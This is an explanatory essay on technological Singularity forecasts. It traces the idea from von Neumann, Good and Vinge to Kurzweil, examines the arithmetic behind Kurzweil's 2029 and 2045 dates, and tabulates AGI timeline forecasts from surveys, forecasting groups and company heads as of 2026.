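# Forecasts of a technological Singularity and human-machine merger, and the objections to them

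## What do people mean by the Singularity?

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book, in which he expects humans to merge with their machines by about 2045. People who take the prospect seriously disagree about what would drive the change, how long it would take and whether humans would have any part in it. In 2013, the researcher Anders Sandberg counted nine overlapping theories of the Singularity (cited in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

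### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Speculation of this sort is older than the electronic computer. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 generalised the doubling rate of coal output into a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, and later for thought itself. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams was not writing about thinking machines, but in 1951 Alan Turing said that a machine that had begun to think would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) lists the remark in a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI.

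The word comes from *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of Ulam's friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam summed up one of their conversations in a single sentence, about how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, although Kurzweil and others print it as von Neumann's own words, and readers cannot tell from it which of the two men chose the term.

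In mathematics, where the term has nothing to do with machine intelligence, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, the function 1/x has no value at zero and grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Near an *essential* singularity, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value without settling towards any of them. If the two mathematicians meant the technical term, it suits an unpredictable future better than one of infinitely fast change, but one sentence is weak evidence that they did.

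Irving John Good, a British mathematician, made machine intelligence the centre of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In passages quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he wrote that human survival depended on building one early, and that it would transform society in a way nobody could imagine.

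Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the word its present use. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his recollection that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and it reproduces the short piece he published in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Borrowing an image from physics, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will pass into something as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This was partly a professional problem for him, because a novelist could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. A story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

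Ten years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the image into an argument, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. The cause of the Singularity, he wrote, would be the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he saw four routes to them:

- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
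- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge compared humans with other animals to explain why everything would then speed up. Natural selection tests a solution only through the survival or death of the creatures that have it. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds able to run such tests faster still would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals, and that they would work on creating even more intelligent minds, in even less time. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

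Vinge also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he read as being about ordinary progress. For him, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. Without it, a world of cheap energy, capable robots and cured diseases would have a glut of technical riches but would not meet his definition.

Kurzweil again emphasised acceleration. The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. The chapter divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of storing information: atoms, DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of that intelligence through the cosmos. The Singularity begins with the merger. Good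 expected machines to leave people behind, but Kurzweil expects people to merge with them until no distinction remains between human and machine. He also quotes Good's paragraph on the last invention, but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile, which Vinge had included.

### Three ideas that Yudkowsky pulled apart

By 2007 the word "Singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, found it annoying. On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), he divided ideas about the Singularity into three schools of thought, and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

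He places Kurzweil in the *accelerating change* school. Its core claim is that advances in technology speed up further advances, so people are wrong to expect the coming decades to bring only about as much change as past ones did. The strong version adds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so a forecaster can say with fair precision when artificial intelligence will arrive.

Vinge represents the *event horizon* view, named after the boundary around a black hole. In this view, all progress so far has come from human brains, and once technology produces something smarter, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable. To know where Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. Likewise, only a superhuman mind could know what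 a superhuman mind would do.

Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, and Yudkowsky counts himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that increases intelligence can lead to better technology, which increases intelligence further. Researchers now usually call this recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems repeatedly produce more capable AI systems. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission in a critical mass of uranium sets off more than one other. If the average is 0.9, the first improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, and the process dies out, whereas at 1.1 the process keeps growing until it meets some physical limit.

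Yudkowsky complained that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. This contradicts the event horizon, because it predicts a world that is supposed to be unpredictable. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because minds that work at the speed of transistors would not develop chips at the pace of human engineers. Yudkowsky does not explain how the event horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict, but a forecast that intelligence will surge until it reaches physical limits is also a claim to know what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

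The event horizon looks like the weakest of the strong claims. A poor chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can predict quite safely who will win, so we may be able to predict some outcomes even when we cannot predict the actions that lead to them. Vinge himself does not consistently treat the future as unknowable. His 1993 paper describes superhuman minds that exchange thoughts at widely varying bandwidths and copy and merge parts of themselves. The labels fit ideas better than they fit people, since in the same paper Vinge bases the Singularity's date on trends in computer hardware and its speed on Good's runaway.

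The division is still useful for weighing evidence. A chart showing a smooth fall in computing costs supports accelerating change, but has little bearing on whether AI research would speed itself up once machines did it. Similarly, doubting that exponential trends will continue does not answer Good's argument, which does not depend on them.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Writing about the Singularity often fails to distinguish extremely fast growth from infinite growth, which follow different kinds of curve. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor over equal periods. Something that doubles each year is 1,024 times as large after ten years and about a million times as large after twenty, but its size is finite on every date, however distant.

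In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks fast enough that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the first doubling takes one year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, so an unlimited number of doublings fits within two years.

| Time elapsed | Size if every doubling takes one year | Size if doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/4 … years |
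|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 years | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 years | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1.998 years | 4.0 | 1,024 |
| 2 years | 4 | no finite value |
| 10 years | 1,024 | no meaning |

The right-hand column follows the formula 2/(2 − t), where t is the time in years. This is the 1/x curve again, with the singularity at t = 2. Its speed of increase is proportional to the square of the size already reached, rather than to the size itself as in exponential growth. No physical process could follow the curve to its end, since the twentieth doubling would have to take about one minute. The formula must therefore fail at some point before the date at which it gives an infinite value. It does not determine whether growth would then level off, collapse or merely continue very fast.

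Kurzweil uses the 1/x curve to explain the word "singularity" but does not claim that technology follows it. He writes that growth rates will stay finite, though growth will look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. He does claim that information technologies grow "double" exponentially, meaning that the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Doubling times shrink in that case too, but roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum grows without limit as terms are added, so a double exponential does not reach infinity at a finite date either.

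The choice of curve matters for dating the Singularity. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a specific date, but an exponential curve has no such point, because every stretch of it has the same shape once the axes are rescaled. The "knee" at which Kurzweil says growth turns explosive therefore moves when the chart covers a longer period. In his parable, a lake owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than one per cent of the water, and returns seven doublings later to find the lake covered and his fish dead. The disaster can be dated only because the lake has a fixed size. A forecaster who relies on exponential growth likewise has to bring in a threshold from outside, such as the computing power of a human brain, and the forecast can be no better than the choice of threshold.

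### Merger, and what a date refers to

None of Yudkowsky's three ideas requires people to merge with machines. Technology could accelerate for centuries without brain implants. The event horizon requires a mind greater than ours, but that mind could come from any source. Good's explosion requires only machines. Merger is compatible with all three ideas (Yudkowsky himself imagines people with brain implants designing the next generation of implants), and Vinge lists it as one of four routes. It could also happen without a Singularity, if implants became common but progress stayed slow. Fisher and Severini accordingly list it separately from the intelligence explosion and the event horizon, and Kurzweil, in his article *Reinventing humanity*, treats the two as distinct when he describes the merger as "coupled with" a sudden explosion in machine intelligence.

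Kurzweil also uses merger to explain how people could keep up with technology after the Singularity. He grants that unenhanced humans could not think fast enough to do so, but he expects people to become much smarter as they merge with the technology, so the horizon would exist only for those who remain unenhanced. If the merger came late or failed, his Singularity would look much more like Vinge's.

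*Merger* here means joining human minds with machines, and it covers several different procedures. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or both. Surgeons might one day replace parts of the brain with artificial ones. Brain emulation, or mind uploading, would produce a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does.

*Transhumanism* is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. It concerns what is desirable, so a transhumanist need not expect a Singularity soon, or ever. In debates about AI, *posthumanism* is the stronger view that humanity should give way to a successor form of being. Vinge's phrase "the Post-Human era" is a forecast, and he did not present it as something to hope for.

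*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all mental work. Definitions vary, and Fisher and Severini set a lower bar, requiring only that it match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks". *Superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is an early name for it. Vinge distinguished a weak form, a mind like ours that runs much faster, from a strong form that thinks better. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never produce a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

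A date for "the Singularity" may refer to the arrival of AGI, the arrival of superintelligence, or the merger of humans with machines. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was for greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil gives 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for a Singularity that includes the merger, so his 2045 and Vinge's 2030 are not estimates of the same event. People also disagree about how far apart these events are. Vinge called the step from machines as smart as humans to smarter ones "only a small leap", in a remark recorded by Elon University. Someone who thinks that step is long and difficult can accept an early date for AGI and reject an early Singularity. Merger depends on surgery and neuroscience as well as software, and could happen well before or well after the other two.

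The Singularity, in any of these senses, need not be a single moment. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff from a soft one, in which the transition lasts for years and people may argue over exactly when it began and ended. He classed Kurzweil's book as describing a soft takeoff. In 2026, several heads of AI companies declared that the Singularity had already begun, a claim that is open to argument only if the takeoff is soft.

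## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil gets both dates by extrapolating the price of computing. He estimates how much computing a human brain does, uses a graph to find the year when that much will be cheap, and allows some time for the software. The graph is good evidence about hardware, but much weaker evidence about software and almost none about joining brains to computers. Kurzweil's own figures for 2045 are also slightly inconsistent.

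### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the products of one stage to create the next. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, so each improvement helps the next come sooner. Success also attracts money, which makes the growth rate itself rise. He estimates that the overall pace of progress doubles every ten years, and that the twenty-first century will therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

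In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he turns this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is the ordinary exponential W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Kurzweil then lets the money spent on computing grow exponentially too, and multiplies the rate of discovery by that spending. This makes the exponent itself grow exponentially, which gives the "double" exponential.

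Kurzweil's model depends almost entirely on the assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. More generally, the rate at which knowledge grows could be proportional to W^a, where W is existing knowledge. Growth is exponential when a is 1 and hyperbolic when a is greater than 1. Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth because matter and energy appear to be finite. He does not work through values below 1, where each discovery makes the next one harder. If a is 1/2, for example, knowledge grows only as the square of time. The equations assume acceleration, and only data can show which value of a is right. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, portrays him as taking the trend for proof that the Singularity is inevitable, but a plausible explanation for a trend does not guarantee that it will continue.

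### The price of computing

The data on computers are much better than the equations. For his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, exponential growth appears as a straight line, but his line curved upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

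The chart covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law applies only to the fifth. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

The usual objection is that exponential growth always stops, as when rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, argues that real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens. If he is right, a quantity that has reached the supposed "knee" of its curve has only about a hundredfold increase left. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve. But he replies that when one technology flattens, engineers move to another, and the successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. The four such moves he counted in the history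 of computing did happen, but they are a small sample from which to infer a fifth.

Kurzweil's projection has also, by his account, matched later data. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Society*, he recalls plotting the data up to 1980 and projecting the curve to 2050. He reports that thirty-six years later computing was "exactly where it should be", and that neither the world wars nor the Depression had visibly affected the line. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he extends the chart to 2023 and finds that a dollar then bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Modis's flattening has not appeared in this series, even though its most recent machines still run on integrated circuits rather than the promised sixth technology.

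The upward bend, however, has gone. The 2024 chart is a roughly straight line, and the book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. The 2005 appendix had fitted a curve with ever shorter doubling times:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

According to this formula, computing should have become about 220,000 times cheaper between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil later reported a gain about one-twentieth that size, which is consistent with exponential growth but not with double exponential growth. The difference between the two is modest for 2029 but very large for 2045, as the arithmetic below shows.

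### Charts of history

Kurzweil claims that evolution and technology in general are accelerating. Chip prices can't support a claim that broad, so he relies on lists of landmark events, such as the first cells, the Cambrian explosion, *Homo sapiens*, writing and the computer. He plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both scales logarithmic. The points fall close to a diagonal line that runs down towards the present.

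Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects that such a chart always points to the present, whenever someone draws it. The geometry supports him, because the wait between one past event and the next can never be longer than the time since the first, so no point can lie above the diagonal. If a historian picks one event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10, the waits are 900 and 90 years, and history seems to be speeding up tenfold. A historian in 1900 who chose events 1,000, 100 and 10 years before that date would have drawn the same line, pointing to 1900.

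The biologist PZ Myers complains that Kurzweil hand-picked the events. Kurzweil replies that he plotted fifteen independent lists, compiled by other people for other purposes, and that they show the same trend. This answers Myers's charge but not Kelly's objection, because all fifteen compilers looked back from roughly the same date. People remember and record the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so the lists share a bias that comparing them can't remove. Lists compiled in 1800 would be a better test, because they should point towards our own time if the acceleration is real and to 1800 if it comes from hindsight.

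Modis also argues that if landmark events come at shrinking intervals, several more of equal importance should have occurred by now, but he finds that they haven't. Someone might propose large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind today's chatbots, as one such landmark, and Modis might disagree. Without a rule for what counts as a landmark, neither could show that the other was wrong.

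Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, points out that an exponential curve has no knee, or point where it suddenly turns steep. Yet Kurzweil has more than once placed one near the present. In 2001 he compared computing to the fable in which grains of rice double on each square of a chessboard, and put his readers at the start of the second half, where the amounts become unmanageable. In 2024 he wrote that the world had entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s.

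These objections seriously weaken the claim that all of history is accelerating towards a point, but they matter much less for 2029 and 2045, which Kurzweil could have derived from the price of computing without citing the Cambrian explosion.

### How much computing does a brain do?

Kurzweil needs a threshold to turn a price curve into a date, and he uses the computing capacity of the human brain. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, put it at 20 million billion calculations per second, as quoted in the blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019). In 2001 he showed the calculation, multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶.

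By 2005 Kurzweil had two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate the brain. In the appendix he uses 10¹⁶ operations per second for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does. Simulating every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹, a thousand times as much. Other estimates fall in the same broad range. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸ for the cortex alone.

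Kurzweil argues that errors of this size hardly matter, because exponential growth soon makes up for them. This holds under his 2005 formula, in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁹ only eight or nine years later. But at the slower pace in his 2024 book, a thousandfold increase takes about 13 years, which is most of the 16 years between 2029 and 2045.

Kurzweil himself has also given a much lower figure. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he recalled having worked out that "about a trillion calculations per second" would match a human, and that this would happen in 2029. The figure that belongs in his argument is his 2005 estimate of 10¹⁶. A trillion is 10¹², ten thousand times lower than that and twenty thousand times lower than his 1999 estimate. It also could not have produced the 2029 date, since by his own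 formula $1,000 would have bought a trillion calculations per second by about 2010. He may have meant a trillion *per dollar*, the unit used in the chart he was describing. That would be 10¹⁵ for $1,000, a price that recent rates of progress would reach in about 2028. In 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* gave his figure as 20 billion, which is a million times too low.

### From cheap hardware to 2029

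Kurzweil's hardware forecasts do not lead directly to 2029. In 1999 he expected a $4,000 computer to match the brain by 2019, and in 2001 he expected a $1,000 computer to do so around 2023. He has always said that hardware is not enough. In *The Singularity*, an interview with Edge, he conceded that the availability of the software was more controversial.

Kurzweil expected the software to come from the brain. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail, work out what each region does, and copy its methods. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he predicted that this reverse engineering would be complete by 2029. AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, summarizes the supporting argument from his 2005 book in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling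 about once a year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts points out that he never converts this into years of software progress. His argument shows that neuroscience was moving fast, but not that it was moving fast enough to meet the 2029 date. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed even the claim that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially.

AI then advanced by a route other than scanning and copying a brain. Today's leading systems are neural networks, webs of simple units that adjust the strength of their connections as they process examples, a design borrowed loosely from biology. Kurzweil has a good explanation for their success. Frank Rosenblatt, an early builder of such networks, told him in 1964 that stacking many layers should make them far more capable, but Rosenblatt had not tried it and died in 1971. For decades, networks with many layers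 needed more computing power and training data than researchers had. Between 1969 and 2016, computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 2.8 billion, and networks with many layers began to work.

This is probably the best argument for Kurzweil's approach. He expected machine intelligence to become feasible when computing was cheap enough, while many people thought it awaited a brilliant insight, and he looks more right than his critics. But the same argument removes a step from his timeline, copying the brain, which was meant to fill the years between cheap hardware and human-level AI. If AGI does arrive in 2029, his forecast will have been right more because of his faith in computing than because of his plan for copying the brain.

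Kurzweil's test for 2029 has become more demanding. In 1999 and 2005 it was the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than most Turing tests use. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who reviewed the 2024 book for JD Supra (2024), reads the test as requiring an AI to equal the top human experts in every field, which no human does. Losey thinks this explains why Kurzweil did not bring his date forward when others did. Kurzweil told Science Friday in 2024 that AI would probably pass the Turing test sooner, but that he saw no reason to change his prediction.

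### The arithmetic behind 2045

The date of the Singularity comes from a different threshold. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from the pages of the 2005 book, and it can be set out in four lines:

1. One brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so 10 billion people perform 10²⁶.
2. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. The world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing. This is 10⁹ times $1,000, so each year's new machines will perform 10³⁵ calculations per second.
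4. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁹, or a billion.

The multiplication is correct, but its result is easy to misread. The factor of a billion compares *one year's output of computers* with all the human brains on Earth, whereas $1,000 would buy computing power equal to that of all those brains. Kurzweil treats the human total as constant, calling the figure of 10²⁶ "for all practical purposes, fixed" in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*.

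The second line conflicts with his appendix, which gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. For 2045, the formula gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so the billion falls to 24 million. A four-year discrepancy would be trivial in most forecasts made forty years ahead, but it suggests that 2045 is less precise than it looks.

AI Impacts raises a more serious problem by asking why the threshold should be a billion. On Kurzweil's figures, each year's new computers would already match the whole human race in the early 2030s. He dismisses that milestone as not yet a profound enough expansion of our intelligence. He may be right, but he gives no reason for thinking that a thousandfold or a millionfold advantage would also fall short. In a question-and-answer piece about the book, Kurzweil wrote, "I set the date for the Singularity", which is accurate in that the date depends on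 the threshold he chose.

The slower growth in Kurzweil's 2024 book is a more serious problem than either of these points. In Science Friday's interview, he said a dollar currently buys 135 billion calculations per second. He also cited a 75-quadrillionfold improvement since 1939, which implies about half a trillion per dollar, the same figure he gave for "today's computers" in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*. If the price-performance of computing keeps doubling every sixteen months, these figures imply that $1,000 will buy between 1 × 10¹⁹ and 5 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045. An annual budget of $10¹² would then buy between 100 and 500 times the computing power of all human brains. That is millions of times less than his 2005 calculation required, and no plausible increase in the budget would make up the difference. At the same pace, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶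 calculations per second until the 2070s.

So Kurzweil's price curve no longer supports the 2045 prediction as he first derived it. He told Science Friday that he was "sticking with that prediction", and he has kept the date but changed what he predicts for it. In 2005, he predicted that the intelligence created in that single year would be a billion times all human intelligence. In a later statement, quoted in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he predicted that people would multiply their "effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. In his 2024 book, people expand their minds "millions-fold".

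### From AGI to the merger

Kurzweil's current forecast is that AI will reach human level in 2029. During the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects the artificial part of a connected mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by then, and millions of times by 2045.

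| Step | Date | What cheaper computing provides | What it does not provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2029 | Hardware to train and run large neural networks | Methods that turn computing into general ability |
| Brains linked to the cloud | 2030s | Computing capacity at the far end of the link | Safe devices that exchange signals with vast numbers of neurons |
| Minds expanded millions-fold | 2045 | Part of the hardware, at a high price per person | A way for a brain to use that capacity as its own thought |

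The hardware projected by the curve comes much closer to meeting this version's requirements than the old one's. Expanding a brain that performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second a millionfold would take 10²² calculations per second. With a sixteen-month doubling time, that would cost roughly $200,000 to $800,000 per person in 2045, in 2023 dollars. Rich people could afford it, and others might share the hardware.

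But however cheap computation becomes, the merger still requires a way to get a computer's results into a living brain. Losey quotes Kurzweil's proposal to use "harmless nanoscale electrodes inserted into the brain through the bloodstream". Trends in computer prices don't show whether surgeons will have such a device in the 2030s, or whether it would be harmless. Kurzweil gets from his first step to his second by hoping that AI will speed up the necessary nanotechnology and medicine, a conjecture that no measured trend supports. A later section covers the progress of actual brain interfaces.

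Losey also reports a regulatory reason for the date. In the closing dialogue of the 2024 book, a sceptic named Cassandra suggests that the US Food and Drug Administration could delay devices that improve the brain. Kurzweil answers that he put the Singularity in the 2040s because of that possibility. Allowing for such a delay is sensible, but in 2005 he reached 2045 by comparing the output of computer factories with the capacity of human brains.

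Even if the link worked, the word "millions-fold" would need defending, because Kurzweil treats a ratio of calculations per second as a ratio of intelligence. Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at very high speed is a reason not to do so. A person connected to a million times more computing might think a million times better, or might mostly just look things up very quickly. Kurzweil compared the future link to a phone that people would no longer have to type into. That would be useful, but it is far from a mind that its owner could not previously have imagined.

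## What dates do other forecasters give, and for which event?

As of November 2026, forecasts of human-level AI range from the end of that year to 2098. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress, and partly because they are predicting different events, from an AI that can take over a company's AI research to machines that could do every job on Earth. Most of the dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it.

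AI Impacts published its newest survey of researchers in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a much smaller poll by the news site Cybernews. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a standing panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Metaculus is a website where anyone may submit and revise forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, extrapolates from recent trends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, finds the group's latest dates a little too early.

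Most of the company heads' dates come second-hand from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). They call for some caution because the article misstates a well-known survey result by seven years. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, mention a forecast by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Lee's Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) discusses the forecast in the State of AI Report, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich.

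| Source | Date made | Event as defined | Median or range | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (the 2023 wording) |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | As above |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 (middle half 2039–2065) | It happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |
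| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047 | As above, also 80% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
| Cybernews poll, in Playtech | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031, calculated from the shares | None stated |
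| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Presumably as above |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, likely by the end of 2028 | No slowdown |
| State of AI Report, in Lee | October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | None stated |
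| Elon Musk (xAI), in TechBullion | January 2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | xAI's infrastructure grows as planned |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), in TechBullion | January 2026 | AGI | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | None stated |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), in TechBullion | By early 2026 | AGI | About 50% by 2030 | None stated |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), in Kokotajlo and colleagues | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years | None stated |

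People who run AI companies, invest in them or extrapolate from their internal data give the earliest dates, while researchers in general give the latest.

### Asking researchers

AI Impacts surveys researchers by email. For the newest round, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, about 10 per cent, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. To ask about timing, AI Impacts either names a year and asks how probable the event is by then, or names a probability and asks for the year. In earlier rounds, its analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and used the year in which the average reached 50 per cent as the headline forecast.

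The newest answers were 21 months old at publication. The survey paper also suggests that its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. If their staff expect AGI as early as their bosses do, including more of them would have given an earlier date than 2042.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Those at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier and less uncertain dates than the others. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so the dates specialists give partly reflect who chose to enter the field.

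Surveys don't show clearly whether laypeople expect advanced AI sooner or later than experts do. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a survey in which the American public gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2026, decades before the experts' date. By 2026, the public gave a later date than experts on at least one question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed at eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, and the public's median was 2037, against 2030 for experts.

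### Every task or every job

The dates in AI Impacts' surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reports that the 2023 survey, with 2,778 respondents, gave even odds that unaided machines will outperform humans in every possible task by 2047. For the full automation of all human occupations, the survey gave even odds by 2116.

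These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet the forecast puts it 69 years later. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered the question about tasks and others the question about occupations, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But both groups came from the same population, and chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference in every round.

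| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

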